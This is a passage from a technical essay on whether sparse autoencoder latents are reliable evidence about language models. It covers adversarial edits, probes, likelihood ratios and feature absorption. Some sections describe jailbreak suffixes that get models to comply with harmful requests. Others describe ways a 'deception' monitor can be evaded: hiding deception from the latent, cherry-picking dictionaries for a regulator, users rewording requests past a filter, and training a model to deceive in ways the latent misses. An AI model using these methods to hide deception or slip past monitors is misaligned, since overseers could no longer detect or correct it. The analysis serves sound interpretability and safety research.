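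The punctuation latent may have kept firing because Gemini's rewrite left most of the punctuation in, not because the label is wrong. It is hard to write a normal document without full stops or apostrophes. A fair test has to confirm that the rewrite removed the concept.

*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) proposes a tighter test for image models. The test compares two images that differ in one attribute and checks whether the latents matched to that attribute change in the right direction. It counts the attribute as present if any of its matched latents fires, so it would not count a concept moving from one latent to another, as happened with the Arabic prefix "al-", as a failure.

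Nobody has applied such a test to the latent that stopped firing on "hurled" when "several times" became "Mesozoic times". The latent might respond to verbs of sudden movement only in believable news reports. If so, it should have stopped firing, because the edit made the report of a stabbing unbelievable.

### Does a one-token edit preserve meaning?

To attribute the flip to the encoder, we have to know that the model's state hardly changed. Li and colleagues support this partly by assuming that the change in meaning per edited token lies between two limits, L₁ and L₂. But this assumption can hold even when a small edit changes the meaning a lot. Suppose, for illustration, that we score differences in meaning from 0 to 100, and that changing "the fee is refundable" to "the fee is not refundable" scores 80. That is one edit, so L₂ must be at least 80. If a long paraphrase of another text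 takes 20 edits and scores 2, L₁ can be at most 2/20, or 0.1. Even with the tightest limits these examples allow, a one-token edit could change the meaning by anything from 0.1 to 80.

The study's substitutions cover much of that range. "Colgate mycelium cut workforce" is garbled, but most readers would still think it was about job losses. The edit that produced "Federated defenses" may have changed the subject altogether. In "Google shares bounce up 18 in trading debut", the search replaced "bounce" with "estate", and a latent rose from 9,715th place to 9th. The researchers had picked that latent because it was active on a headline about baseball owners seeking a ballpark deal. If the latent is related to property, it responded correctly to "estate".

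Even a nonsense token carries information for a language model. Programming code in the middle of a headline suggests that the text is corrupted or came from a web page with code mixed in, and the model has to predict what comes next in such a text.

Li and colleagues partly concede the point. Their untargeted attacks worked better in deeper layers, and they suggest that this is due to the model rather than the SAE, because minor edits can cause disproportionate changes in the model's activations. This is hard to reconcile with their abstract's claim that the attacks did not notably affect those activations.

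### What a probe leaves out

The claim about activations rests mainly on probes, which still detected the broad subject of the edited texts. A linear probe takes the dot product of the activation and a fixed vector p, adds an offset, and gives a positive result if the total is above zero. An edit that moves the activation by δ therefore changes the score by p·δ, which is zero if δ is perpendicular to p. Activations in Gemma2-9B have 3,584 dimensions, so they could move any distance in 3,583 independent directions without changing the score.

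Suppose an activation has two dimensions, with value (3, 4), and a probe reads only the first number. If an edit changes the activation to (3, −4), the probe's score is still 3. But the activation has moved by 8, more than its original length of 5, and now points in a very different direction. A latent that read the second number would correctly stop firing.

A probe's score could also fall from 3 to 0.1 without changing its yes-or-no answer. More probes would help, particularly for the narrower concepts that the flipped latents are supposed to represent. A probe for "retail company" could be more informative about the Office Depot headline than the probe for "business" is.

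The measurement that is missing is a direct comparison of how far the latents moved with how far the activation moved:

R = (‖z′ − z‖ / ‖z‖) ÷ (‖h′ − h‖ / ‖h‖)

The bars stand for the length of a vector, and the primes mark values after the edit. Suppose the latents changed by 60%. If the activation changed by only 5%, R is 12, and we'd have good reason to suspect the encoder or a large number of latents near the cutoff. If the activation changed by 50%, R is 1.2, and the latents may just reflect a change in the model itself. Li and colleagues don't report distances between activations, so their results are compatible with either explanation.

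We would also need the same ratio for synonyms and for randomly chosen tokens, since we don't know what value is normal. *From Perturbation Sensitivity to Sparse Autoencoder Feature Interpretation* (Cao, Li and Zhu, 2026) shows how much such a comparison can matter in models of brain signals. The researchers removed the alpha rhythm (8–12 Hz) from electrical recordings of the brain. The resulting change in how often latents fired was 7.33 times as large as the change from removing an equally wide band of higher frequencies. That ratio overstates the evidence that the latents track alpha waves, because removing alpha also distorted the signal far more. When the researchers made the two edits equally large, the ratio fell to 1.42.

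Some theoretical work tries to limit R in advance. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) assumes that an SAE's reconstruction can move at most L times as far as the activation, and derives from this a limit on how much the reconstruction error can grow. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) proves a similar limit for the latents themselves, under a training objective of its own:

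L ≤ 1 / (2√(2λ₂))

When λ₂, one of the weights in the objective, is 0.125, the ideal latents can move no further than the activation does. The SAEs that Li and colleagues attacked don't guarantee this. A JumpReLU latent with a cutoff of 1 jumps from 0 to 1 when its input crosses the cutoff, however small the step, and TopK latents jump in the same way when one replaces another in the top k. So it would make sense to calculate R both from the latents and from their inputs. If R were large only for the latents, that would suggest the cutoff is the cause.

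Even a small change in an activation could have a large effect on the model if it is in the right direction. Researchers could check this by copying the activation from the edited text into a run on the original text and seeing whether the output changes.

### Errors or unfamiliar features

Image classifiers are fragile in a similar way. Changes too small for people to notice can make a classifier call a dog a cat, and researchers have argued for years about whether the classifier is making a mistake or responding to something real. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) argues that it is responding to patterns that do predict the right answer in ordinary data, but are easy to disturb and mean nothing to people. Ilyas and colleagues altered images so that a classifier would mistake them for another class, labelled them with that wrong class, and trained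 new classifiers on them. The new classifiers did surprisingly well on ordinary images, so the alterations must have carried real information about the wrong class.

Nakkiran replied the same year with alterations designed to fool one network but not others trained the same way. New classifiers trained on these alterations learned almost nothing. Both kinds of adversarial example seem to exist, although the purely erroneous kind took special effort to make.

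If the same is true of latents, "mycelium" may carry a pattern that the model really uses, and the latents that changed were responding to it. We would then be wrong to expect the labels to cover everything the model responds to. If the flips are instead errors, the labels may be fine and the readings wrong.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, offer another answer, based on the way networks pack overlapping concepts together. Reading the strength of concept j from an activation gives

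v_j·h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_j·v_i)

where a_j is the concept's true strength, the v's are directions of length 1, and the sum runs over all the other concepts. Suppose concept j is absent, and an attacker raises 20 others by only 0.1 each. If each overlaps with v_j by 0.3, the reading for j is 20 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6. Ordinary inputs rarely line up so many overlaps in the same direction, but a search can look for exactly those that do. On this view, the classifiers in the 2019 experiment learned something useful because the alterations were mixtures of useful concepts.

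In small networks that squeezed 100 features into 20 dimensions, Gorton and Lewis found that more superposition made attacks more effective. Training the networks to resist attacks also reduced their superposition on the same kind of data. The first result could arise simply because a network with more features gives an attacker more to work with, but that wouldn't explain the second.

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, went further and predicted the attacks. They calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps in a small network, and the attacks found by search pointed in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 is identical). When they gave the network enough dimensions to keep its classes apart, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded. They conclude that interference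 is sufficient for this kind of vulnerability, but not necessary. They also tested image classifiers, though not language models, and the classifiers fitted the theory best when they had a narrow layer built in to force superposition.

Interference can affect the model's own computation or only the SAE's reading of it. If later layers also pick up the false reading, the model treats an absent concept as present. A latent that fires is then wrong about the text, but it accurately reflects the fragile model's computation and remains good evidence of what the model is computing. But later layers may ignore a weak false reading that the SAE's encoder picks up, in which case the latent is wrong about the model as well.

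The model's behaviour helps distinguish these explanations. Attacks on image classifiers aim to change the classifier's answer, and the latents change with it. Gorton and Lewis found that a strong attack on ResNet18, an image classifier, raised the average number of active latents in its last stage from 126 to 351. Li and colleagues attacked the SAE instead, and the model's summary of the text usually stayed on the same topic, so it is unlikely that their edits generally fooled the model about the main subject.

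If fragile models are part of the problem, SAEs should work better on more robust ones. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstructed the activations of attack-resistant versions of ResNet18 more accurately. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (2026) reports the same result for another model, but the error was only 2.65% lower. Better reconstruction also doesn't show that the latents are more stable, as the GPT-2 results demonstrate.

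### Running the model on its own reconstruction

The latents leave out a remainder of each activation, h − ĥ. In April 2026, Saiyed and colleagues tested how removing this remainder affects attacks. They inserted existing SAEs into six models from the Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, so that later layers received ĥ instead of h. They then tried to make the models comply with harmful requests by adding 20 tokens found by Greedy Coordinate Gradient, the search method that Li and colleagues adapted.

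Suffixes optimised against the original models succeeded 59.4% of the time on those models, but 17.5% of the time with the SAEs in place. Stronger compression, with fewer latents used at once, disrupted them more. In Gemma-2 9B, their success rate fell from 77.3% without an SAE to 21.2% with one that used about 310 latents at once, and to 0.9% with one that used about 11. The trend was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, where the rate fell from 2.3% to 0.5%.

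The obvious interpretation is that the suffixes worked partly through information in the remainder. If so, anyone who relies on latents would miss a cause of the harmful behaviour. The sparsest dictionaries, which are the easiest to read, would also leave out the most.

A less interesting explanation is that a suffix tuned to one model by a search may stop working after almost any disturbance. Saiyed and colleagues cite a defence that adds random noise to a model's inputs, which cut the success of this attack on the Vicuna model from 94% to 0%. Because the noise was random, that result is not evidence that it removed a particular piece of information. Adding random noise of the same size as h − ĥ would test whether the effect depends on what the dictionary discards or only on how much it discards.

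An SAE's reconstruction also keeps enough information for an attack to succeed. When Saiyed and colleagues optimised the suffixes against the models with SAEs inserted, the success rate was 23.2% overall and 38.1% for Gemma-2 9B. The SAE's depth matters too, since with an SAE at layer 35 of Gemma-2 9B, 51.4% of the suffixes made for the original model still worked.

These attacks activate largely different latents from random text. The sets of latents that different suffixes activated had an average overlap of 0.36 (shared latents divided by all the latents in either set), compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. Saiyed and colleagues take this as a sign that attacks converge on a common set of latents, but random texts overlapped with one another by 0.33, so the suffixes are hardly more alike than random texts are.

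The SAEs also discarded something that at least one model needed to behave well. With no suffix, Llama 8B complied with 18.8% of the harmful requests normally and 26.1% with the SAE in place. One possible reason is the gap that Sharkey and colleagues describe, in which a dictionary has no good latent for refusing a harmful request. If so, part of the model's tendency to refuse was in the remainder that the SAE failed to reconstruct, and an investigator reading the latents would have missed it even without an attacker.

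## The argument that natural data make worst-case inputs irrelevant

A defender of latents can reply that Li and colleagues measured the wrong quantity. The customer who asked about the fee was not trying to move any latents, and nobody ran a search to insert words like "mycelium" and "UITableView", which do not turn up in the middle of questions about refunds. The investigator needs to know how often the "deception" latent is wrong on questions like this one. A worst-case search measures how wrong somebody could make the latent on questions built for that purpose, and that error can be very large even when the latent is almost never wrong on ordinary questions.

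The reply depends on how we measure evidence. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which for a firing latent is

LR = P(fires | concept present) ÷ P(fires | concept absent)

The vertical bar means "given that". When the latent fires, we multiply the odds we gave the concept being present before looking at the latent by LR to get the updated odds. When it doesn't fire, we use a separate ratio, with "stays silent" in place of "fires", which lowers the odds if it is below 1.

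Each of these probabilities is an average over the inputs that actually reach the model. Say that the latent fires by mistake on a fraction f of ordinary concept-free inputs. Somebody builds a share s of the concept-free inputs to trigger it, and a fraction a of those attempts succeed. Then

P(fires | concept absent) = (1 − s)·f + s·a

A better search raises a but doesn't change s, which depends on who sends inputs to the model and why. If s is zero, a drops out of the formula, so it doesn't matter how many variants of the customer's question would fool the latent. The latent can still be good evidence, just as a smoke alarm that cigarettes can set off is good evidence of fire in a building where nobody smokes.

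### A worked example with invented numbers

All the numbers in this example are invented. A concept is present in 1% of inputs. Its latent fires in 90% of those and in 0.5% of the rest. Out of 100,000 inputs, we would expect:

| | Latent fires | Latent stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Concept absent | 495 | 98,505 | 99,000 |

The likelihood ratio of a firing is 0.9 ÷ 0.005, or 180. Of the 1,395 inputs on which the latent fires, 900 contain the concept, so a firing raises the probability that the concept is present from 1% to about 65%. When the latent doesn't fire, the probability falls to 100 ÷ 98,605, or about 0.1%. The latent is therefore useful, even though about a third of its firings are false alarms.

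If someone designs one in every 10,000 concept-free inputs to trigger the latent, and 60% of those attempts succeed, the ratio falls from 180 to 178. The probability that the concept is present when the latent fires is still about 64%. The natural-data argument is most persuasive here, because most of the attacks succeed and yet a firing is almost as strong evidence as before.

Real latents can have much higher ratios. Bricken and colleagues' figures for their Arabic-script latent imply a ratio of about 3,300, since a firing raised the odds of Arabic script from about 1:770 to a little over 4:1. Even the weakest firings, only a quarter of which were on Arabic script, had a ratio of about 260.

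### What selection does to the numbers

A firing is weaker evidence when attacks are more common. If 1% of the concept-free inputs are built to trigger the latent and 60% of those succeed, the false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 1.095%. The likelihood ratio falls by more than half, to about 82, and the probability that the concept is present after a firing falls to about 45%. That is still 45 times the probability before the firing.

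Concealment does more damage. Suppose people hide the concept in their inputs by silencing the latent in 90% of the cases where it would have fired. It now fires on 90 of the 1,000 concept cases and stays silent on 910. When the latent is silent, the probability of the concept is 910 ÷ 99,415, or about 0.92%. The probability was 1% before anyone looked at the latent, so the investigator learns almost nothing from its silence.

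| | Likelihood ratio of a firing | Probability after a firing | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 180 | 65% | 0.10% |
| False alarms built into 1% of concept-free inputs | 82 | 45% | 0.10% |
| Latent silenced in 90% of the concept cases where it would have fired | 18 | 15% | 0.92% |

The 60% and 90% success rates are loosely based on what Li and colleagues achieved with one-token edits against latents they could inspect. The frequency of attempts at such edits is a guess.

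Both attacks are rare in the traffic as a whole. Of 100,000 inputs, 990 were specially built to cause false alarms and 810 were successfully edited to hide the concept. Their effects differ so much because the false alarms are spread over the 99,000 inputs without the concept, whereas the edits all fall on the 1,000 inputs that contain it. Whether an inactive feature is reliable evidence that the concept is absent therefore depends on the share of concept-containing inputs that were edited, even if fewer than 1% of all inputs were tampered with. That share can be close to 100% if the people involved have a reason to hide what they are doing, as they do with fraud and deception but not with Arabic script.

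The argument is also weaker for very precise latents than for mediocre ones. A latent that fires on 90% of inputs with the concept and only one in 100,000 without it has a likelihood ratio of 90,000. Attacking one input in 10,000, which barely affected the first latent, would cut this ratio to about 13,000. When natural false alarms are that rare, a few deliberate ones can outnumber them. A small amount of selection therefore lowers the ratio most for the latents that look best on natural data, though 13,000 is still excellent.

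### How far defenders of latents go

The published defences of SAEs mostly rest on a narrower claim than the likelihood-ratio argument. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that SAEs are especially good for discovering concepts a researcher could not have named in advance, even if other methods are better at acting on concepts the researcher already has in mind. In one of their examples, researchers studying which news headlines attract readers trained an SAE on numerical representations of the headlines, picked out the latents that predicted engagement, and turned their labels into hypotheses, such as that headlines about a certain subject get more clicks.

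A researcher can then check such a hypothesis without the latent, by marking which headlines contain the concept and counting the clicks. This check would reveal whether the latent had fired on only some of the relevant headlines. Peng and colleagues conclude that unreliable latents do limited harm in discovery, because researchers can catch the problem later, but directly harm detection and steering. They don't discuss adversarial inputs, and their argument about discovery relies on this later correction, not on errors being rare.

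That reason covers only some of the errors. A second look at the data catches a false lead, but if the relevant latent is missing from the dictionary or inactive throughout the sample, the investigator never forms a hypothesis to check. For the customer's chatbot, an active "deception" latent can reasonably prompt someone to compare the answer with the company's refund policy. Peng and colleagues' case for discovery does not justify skipping that comparison when the latent is inactive.

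In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's interpretability team, announced that they were making basic SAE research a lower priority, but they still saw a use for SAEs in exploratory debugging. They argued that a tool could be useful without finding a model's true concepts, and that a decent approximation might be enough. Their example fits the discovery model well. While building a test for harmful requests, they used latents to find and then remove formatting differences between the harmful and harmless examples, such as prompts that ended in brackets, which a classifier could have exploited without detecting harm. It didn't matter whether an adversarial search could have fooled those latents, because anyone could see the brackets in the prompts. The team thought it could probably have found the differences without an SAE, given more time. At detecting harmful requests,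 single latents did much worse than ordinary probes.

*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (Freiesleben and König, 2023), a general critique of explanation methods, makes an argument closer to the natural-data one. It objects that many methods test a model on inputs unlike anything in its training data, where its behaviour is close to arbitrary. Models trained on the same data and equally accurate on ordinary cases can disagree about such inputs. For most purposes, the paper argues, we care about how a model behaves where it is at least supposed to be competent. A headline containing "UITableView" is arguably outside that region, and how the latents respond to it may tell us little about how they respond to headlines that people write.

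Freiesleben and König, who were not writing about SAEs, accept that unusual inputs are useful for debugging and for checking robustness. They argue that fooling an explanation method by slightly changing the model doesn't prove the method wrong, since any simple explanation must leave out some aspects of a complicated model. But they consider such results important because the results show how hard explanations are to interpret, and they recommend drawing conclusions from several kinds of evidence. Their position is more modest than the claim that worst-case inputs are irrelevant.

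*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives the idea of averaging over cases its most general form. It scores an explanation e by its expected error,

L(e) = E[D(q, e)]

where q is a question about the model, D(q, e) is the size of the error that e makes on it, and E is the average over a distribution of questions that the researcher has declared in advance. A question that almost never comes up hardly affects the score. However, the paper is mainly a warning about false discoveries, and it does not favour natural data over any other kind. The researcher may declare a distribution full of attacks, and the score will then depend on them.

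### Cooperative and adversarial contexts

Whether s is likely to be near zero depends on what the people involved want. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) classify the uses of explanations on this basis. In a cooperative context, everyone wants the most helpful explanation. Their examples include developers debugging a model, scientists, and a company working with doctors to build a skin cancer detection tool that the doctors will use.

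In an adversarial context, interests conflict, as when a bank must explain a loan refusal to an applicant who wants to contest it as discriminatory. The bank knows that the applicant may use the explanation against it. Bordt and colleagues consider methods that explain one decision at a time, for example by listing the facts that counted most or by stating how much more income would have changed the outcome. Many explanations can fit the same decision, so the bank can choose one that suits it, and the applicant has no good way to tell. Bordt and colleagues conclude that such explanations are useful in cooperative contexts but "pointless or even harmful" in adversarial ones.

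Li and colleagues borrow these terms and grant that SAEs show promise in cooperative contexts. But their adversary is mostly a user who words a prompt so that a safety system based on latents detects nothing wrong, whereas Bordt and colleagues mean the party that provides the explanation. The difference matters because the natural-data argument is about inputs, and a provider can mislead people without changing any inputs.

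Suppose a company has to show a regulator that its chatbot does not deceive customers. It trains ten dictionaries on the same model, runs them on natural customer questions, and presents one in which the "deception" latent stays silent. If the chatbot does deceive, and each dictionary independently has a 10% chance of missing this, the chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. The regulator believes silence is a tenth as probable for a deceptive chatbot as for an honest one, when it is actually about two-thirds as probable. In practice the dictionaries would probably miss many of the same things, which would give the company less to choose from, but it could also vary the layer, the threshold and the labels.

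The same firing can therefore be good evidence in one context and poor evidence in another. An engineer at the company who wants to know why the chatbot gives bad answers about fees has no reason to fear that someone has manipulated the latents, but the customer's lawyer, who receives the same list from the company during a dispute, does.

### What the argument requires

The natural-data argument works only if nothing has selected the inputs, or the dictionary, for their effect on the latent. To support a claim that a concept is absent, this has to hold among the cases where the concept is present, which are usually those the investigator knows least about. Inspecting the text will catch clumsy edits like "Mesozoic times", but not a fluent sentence that someone chose from a hundred others because the latent missed it.

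The error rates must also come from the same kind of data as the case at hand. A ratio of 180 measured on web pages would fall to 18 in customer-service chats if the latent's false alarms were ten times as common there. Freiesleben and König's objection to unfamiliar inputs therefore applies to defenders of latents too. If they dismiss attacks for being unlike ordinary data, they can't assume that error rates carry over from one kind of ordinary data to another.

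Finally, the conclusion has to be about typical cases. The latent in the example is accurate, yet on a million inputs it would miss the concept 1,000 times with no attacker involved. That may be acceptable to someone who wants to find examples of a problem or estimate how common it is, but not to someone who wants to show that the problem never occurs. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* argues for accepting this limit and trying to raise the chance of catching a misaligned model rather than seeking near-certainty. On this view, interpretability adds a signal whose errors differ from those of other methods. For example, if a second method has a likelihood ratio of only 10, and its errors are independent of the latent's, then agreement between the two raises the probability in the false-alarm example from 45% to 89%.

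Even where all of this holds, the argument defends the latent as an indicator but doesn't establish what it represents. The "deception" latent might actually respond to evasive talk about money. In a company's refund chats, deception and evasive talk about money may nearly always occur together, so the likelihood ratio for deception is high under either description, and we can't tell from those chats which description is right. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* makes this point formally. If at least one explanation answers every question perfectly, removing questions from the distribution can never reduce the number of explanations that do so, and may increase it. Unusual inputs are valuable because they separate explanations that agree on common ones. From the start, Bricken and colleagues wanted a latent's description to make sense on a diverse dataset, potentially including artificial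 examples designed to test it.

The argument also does little to support reading the whole list of active latents as a summary of the model's state, because swapping in ordinary synonyms changed much of that list in Li and colleagues' tests.

### Selection without an attacker

Investigators can undermine the argument by searching many latents and reporting whichever looks worst. Suppose that 200 latents in a dictionary have alarming labels such as "deception", "manipulation" and "secrecy", and that each fires by mistake on 0.5% of innocent conversations. If the mistakes are independent, at least one of these latents will fire on 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or 63%, of innocent conversations. The likelihood ratio for the reported evidence is then at most 1.6, even if a guilty conversation always triggers at least one of them. The investigator may still quote a ratio of 180, which would be right for a single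 latent chosen beforehand.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its title from a famous case of this mistake. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis detected activity related to the people's emotions because it tested many points in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. The paper reproduces the effect with an untrained language model, whose weights were random. Using 300 sentences from film reviews, it tested many components of the model's activations for a correlation with positive or negative sentiment, and some passed the usual threshold for significance. Correcting for the number of tests removes this particular error. The paper exempts exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, from its demands. That exemption covers Peng and colleagues' case for SAEs, but it no longer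 applies once an investigator presents a latent as proof.

Searching over inputs has the same effect as searching over latents. A tester who tries 200 innocent prompts has the same 63% chance of making one chosen latent fire at least once. Some methods construct the input that activates a unit most strongly, and Freiesleben and König include these among the methods that use inputs from outside the data distribution. A tester who finds a prompt this way and cites the firing as evidence about the model is relying on the kind of input that is irrelevant according to the natural-data argument.

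Users can find inputs that evade a latent without knowing that latents exist. Once a company uses a latent to block requests, people who are blocked will reword their requests and try again. If each rewording of a harmful request has an independent 10% chance of not activating the latent, there is a 65% chance that at least one of ten attempts gets through. People then share the wordings that worked. The company soon receives harmful requests that mostly don't activate the latent, written by people who ran no gradient search and only wanted an answer. The error rates it measured before installing the filter no longer apply, because the filter changed how people word their requests.

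Training can also select against a latent. If a developer penalises a model whenever the "deception" latent fires, the penalty falls whether the model stops deceiving or starts deceiving in a way the latent doesn't register. Using the latent only to choose among finished versions of the model is safer. A deceptive version may still get through, but at the latent's existing error rate, whereas training against the latent can change that rate. This can happen even when customers' questions are entirely natural, because training changes the model that answers them.

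## How reliable latents are on ordinary and shifted data

The natural-data argument assumes that latents are rarely wrong on non-adversarial inputs. The worked example used an invented latent that fires on 90% of inputs that contain its concept. Measurements on real latents suggest that 90% is about right for some and much too high for others.

### How often latents fire when they should

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) estimated how reliably a latent fires on texts similar to those that activate it. For each latent, they collected 15 short passages that activated it from 2 million tokens of text, including the ten that activated it most strongly. They gave these passages to GPT-4.1-mini, which wrote ten similar ones. For example, if a latent fires on mentions of watermelons, the new passages should also mention watermelons. The latent's sensitivity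 is the share of the new passages on which it fires.

GPT-4.1-mini did not see the latent's label. If it had written passages from the label and the latent had not fired, the researchers could not have told whether the label was wrong or the latent was unreliable. But because the passages weren't based on the label, a high score doesn't show that the latent fires on everything the label describes. A "deception" latent that fires only on crude fraud could score close to 1, because the examples and the new passages would all be about crude fraud.

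In public SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92–0.94 with 65,000 latents and 0.85–0.87 with 1 million, so the larger SAEs missed about twice as many passages. Sensitivity also fell as size increased in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared. At a given size, it was higher in SAEs that let more latents fire at once. Templeton and colleagues' largest SAE, with 34 million latents, is far outside the tested range, but the trend suggests its sensitivity could be lower still.

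Some latents did much worse than the average. Of 1,347 latents from a 1-million-latent dictionary, all of which scored at least 0.9 out of 1 on an automated interpretability test, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. An investigator who looked only at the passages that activate these latents would have no reason to distrust them.

GPT-4.1-mini doesn't seem to have caused the misses. In a blind test, human raters compared 62 of the passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that did activate it. They judged 79% of the failed passages indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of a control group of real examples. They considered only one of the 62 unrelated.

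A more serious limitation is that the study excluded latents that fired too rarely to supply 15 examples, and those that often stopped firing when the researchers cut the passage down to ten tokens on either side. These exclusions removed 79% of the latents sampled from the 1-million-latent dictionary. The averages therefore describe common latents that need little context, whereas a latent for deception may be rare and need more context. Huang and colleagues did test rare latents, using paraphrases that people had checked for meaning. In one test, the latents stayed active on 69% of the paraphrases, or 76% after the researchers trained the SAE to keep its ranking of latents stable.

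### When a specific latent takes over

One cause of missed firings is feature absorption, in which a general latent does not fire on some of its cases because a more specific latent fires instead. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) identified and named it in *A is for Absorption*.

The researchers' main example is a latent in Gemma-2-2B that seems to detect words beginning with S. It fires on most of them, but not on "short", which has its own latent. The "short" latent points about a fifth as much in the "starts with S" direction as the main latent does, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it adds a similar amount of that direction to the reconstruction. Removing the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. Removing it had little effect once the researchers had deleted its "starts with S" component. The model therefore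 represented the fact that "short" begins with S, and the SAE captured this information in a latent whose label doesn't mention spelling.

SAE training rewards this arrangement. Let w₁ be the direction for "starts with S" and w₂ the direction for everything else about "short", so that the activation for "short" is w₁ + w₂. A dictionary with one latent for each direction needs two latents to reconstruct this activation, but if the second latent has the direction w₁ + w₂ instead, it can reconstruct the activation equally well on its own.

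Chanin and colleagues showed this with artificial activations. A general feature was present in 25% of inputs, and a specific feature in 5%, always together with the general one. A dictionary with a separate latent for each feature would use 0.25 + 0.05 = 0.30 latents per input on average. With absorption it uses 0.25, because the specific latent represents both features when they occur together. The SAE learned the absorbing solution, but it recovered each feature correctly when the features occurred independently.

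An investigator's concepts often have this structure. Suppose a dictionary contains a latent for deception and another for misleading statements about prices. If the second absorbs the first, the "deception" latent will not fire when the chatbot misleads the customer about the fee. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a similar example: a latent for numbers stops firing on dates and percentages once those have their own latents.

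Because of absorption, an edit can also switch off a latent by accident. Replacing "small" with "short" would probably switch off the "starts with S" latent, even though both words start with S.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that average rates reached about 0.35 and rose with the dictionary's size and sparsity. It cautions that these rates are specific to the spelling task and to how the researchers measured absorption. Their method counts a case only if the main latents do not activate at all and a single other latent clearly takes over, so the true rate for spelling is probably higher. The rate for deception could be higher or lower, and it would be much harder to measure.

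As with the Arabic-script latents, an investigator would have to read the whole group of related latents. Labels are a poor guide to which latents belong in the group, since an investigator would have little reason to look for spelling information in a latent labeled "short".

### Training on masked text

In *Improving Robustness in Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026) tried to prevent absorption by breaking up the word combinations that encourage it. They replaced a random 30% of the tokens in each training text with "...", ran the text through the language model, and trained the SAE on the resulting activations. They hoped this would produce general latents that work even without the words that usually surround them.

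Narayanaswamy and colleagues measured absorption with a standard score, reversed so that higher is better. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* explains the original score with an example. If a concept appears ten times, and in three of those cases its main latent does not activate but other latents cover the concept, absorption is 30%. With about 20 latents active per token, masking raised the reversed score from 86.1 to 88.5 in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and from 90.8 to 94.6 in Gemma-2-2B. If we read the reversed score as 100 minus the absorption rate, absorption fell from about 14% to 12% in the first model and from 9% to 5% in the second.

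The benefit of masking mostly shrank as more latents were allowed to fire. In Gemma-2-2B with about 80 active latents, masking worsened the score from 99.0 to 97.3, so the paper's claim of a consistent reduction is too strong. The dictionaries also had only 4,096 latents, and Chanin and colleagues found more absorption in larger dictionaries. We therefore don't know whether masking would help much with the dictionaries that investigators use.

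Masking also helped somewhat when the data changed. The researchers trained classifiers on the latents and tested them on eight datasets that differed from the training data. Masking improved the average result by 1.5 points for Pythia and 2.4 points for Gemma, but classifiers trained directly on the models' activations still did better. The researchers did not test whether latents persist when a word is changed. Masking might help with that too, because it exposes the SAE to contexts with words missing.

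### Comparing latents with ordinary probes

If latents correspond to the concepts a model uses, a classifier built from a few relevant latents should need less training data than an ordinary probe and perform better on unfamiliar data. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as deciding whether a headline appeared on the front page or whether one sentence follows from another. Most of the results come from Gemma-2-9B.

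With so many SAEs to choose from, one will beat the probes on some task by luck. To account for this, the researchers picked the method that did best on validation data for each task, then measured it on separate test data. With plenty of training data, they picked an SAE classifier for 14 of the 113 tasks, and including SAE classifiers among the options made the average result slightly worse.

SAEs didn't help on average in harder conditions either. The researchers cut the training data to as few as two examples and made one class as rare as 5% of the data. They also randomly flipped up to half of the training labels and compared an SAE classifier directly with an ordinary probe, and the SAE again had no advantage. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes these results as "substantially more negative" than the ones the researchers had posted a few months earlier.

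Some apparent successes of SAEs came from comparing them with weak baselines. When a classifier could use each latent's highest value anywhere in the text, instead of its value at the last token, SAEs beat last-token probes on 20% of 60 sampled tasks, up from 2%. The figure fell to 9% when ordinary probes also had a good way to use the whole text.

Ordinary probes also did better on eight datasets in which the test data differed from the training data. In one, the task was to detect the phrase "living room", and the test texts were translated from English into French. A latent labelled "mentions of living rooms" had an AUC of 0.99 in English. (AUC is the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one, so guessing gives 0.5.) In French its AUC was 0.64, and it didn't fire on the French phrase for "living room" at all. An investigator who had validated the latent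 only in English would have greatly overestimated how well it works in a French conversation.

Other latents work across languages, as Templeton and colleagues' Golden Gate Bridge latent did. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compared which latents in Gemma-3-27B were active on 300 sentences as their language, script or wording changed. It found that some latents respond to meaning even when the text looks completely different. An investigator therefore has to check each latent in the language being studied.

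Kantamneni and colleagues also found wrong or misleading labels among the latents that did best on each task. One latent recognised places in Italy almost perfectly (AUC 0.989), but its automatically generated label was "names of researchers and scientific authors", so a search of the labels for "Italy" would have missed it. Another latent distinguished AI-written from human-written text with an AUC of 0.82, but it mostly responded to punctuation, because the AI-written texts in that dataset were more likely to end with a full stop. The latent detected the punctuation correctly, but it would fail as evidence of AI authorship on any dataset without that difference.

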